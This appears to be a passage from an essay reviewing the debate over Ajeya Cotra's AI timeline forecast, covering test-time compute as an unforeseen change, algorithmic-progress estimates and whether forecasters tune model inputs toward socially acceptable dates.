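Alexander had also claimed that AI had progressed without the kind of unforeseen change Yudkowsky expected. Critics replied that test-time compute, the extra computation reasoning models use while working on an answer, was such a change. They said OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than 10 times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement, they argued, came from test-time compute, which Cotra's model didn't include.

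Alexander accepts that time horizons began growing faster in 2024 because of test-time compute, but he considers the change too small to matter on Cotra's scale. Others who defended her added that longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model and past some point costs more than hiring a person, so it can't keep adding gains as larger training runs have.

The change looks bigger than Alexander allows. If progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, as nostalgebraist finds, the speed-up has added the equivalent of about 1 OOM of effective compute each year since, or about a year of progress at the earlier rate. Forecasters can call this algorithmic progress in hindsight, but they could not have predicted it from any trend available in 2020. Yudkowsky was therefore right that new methods could overtake the forecast, though this method built on large language models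 rather than replacing them.

### Working back from an acceptable answer

One commenter replied that a better estimate of algorithmic progress might not have changed Cotra's published date. They suggested that if she had used a faster rate, social pressure might have led her to adjust other inputs until the answer sounded reasonable again, though they did not accuse her of doing this deliberately. As evidence, they noted that her 2022 update moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it more to reflection and conversation than to events.

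Alexander answered that Cotra had little choice about this input because she had found only one suitable study. He also said that adjusting its result in the other direction would still have left her forecast far too late. The approximation supports him, since using that study's unadjusted halving time of 16 months and no ceiling moves the medium-horizon date only from 2044 to 2041.

But Cotra had more freedom in choosing the ceilings, the weights on the anchors and the 3 OOM she added to the lifetime figure, because no study determined them. Several of these choices made the forecast later, which is compatible with both honest caution and social pressure. Her reasoning is public, so critics can see where she relied on judgment.

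Later models still leave forecasters room to tune them to fit their expectations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes many of its settings as intuitive guesses, and Lifland moved its median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, but in 2025 he moved his forecast later because he trusted the model more than his own judgment.
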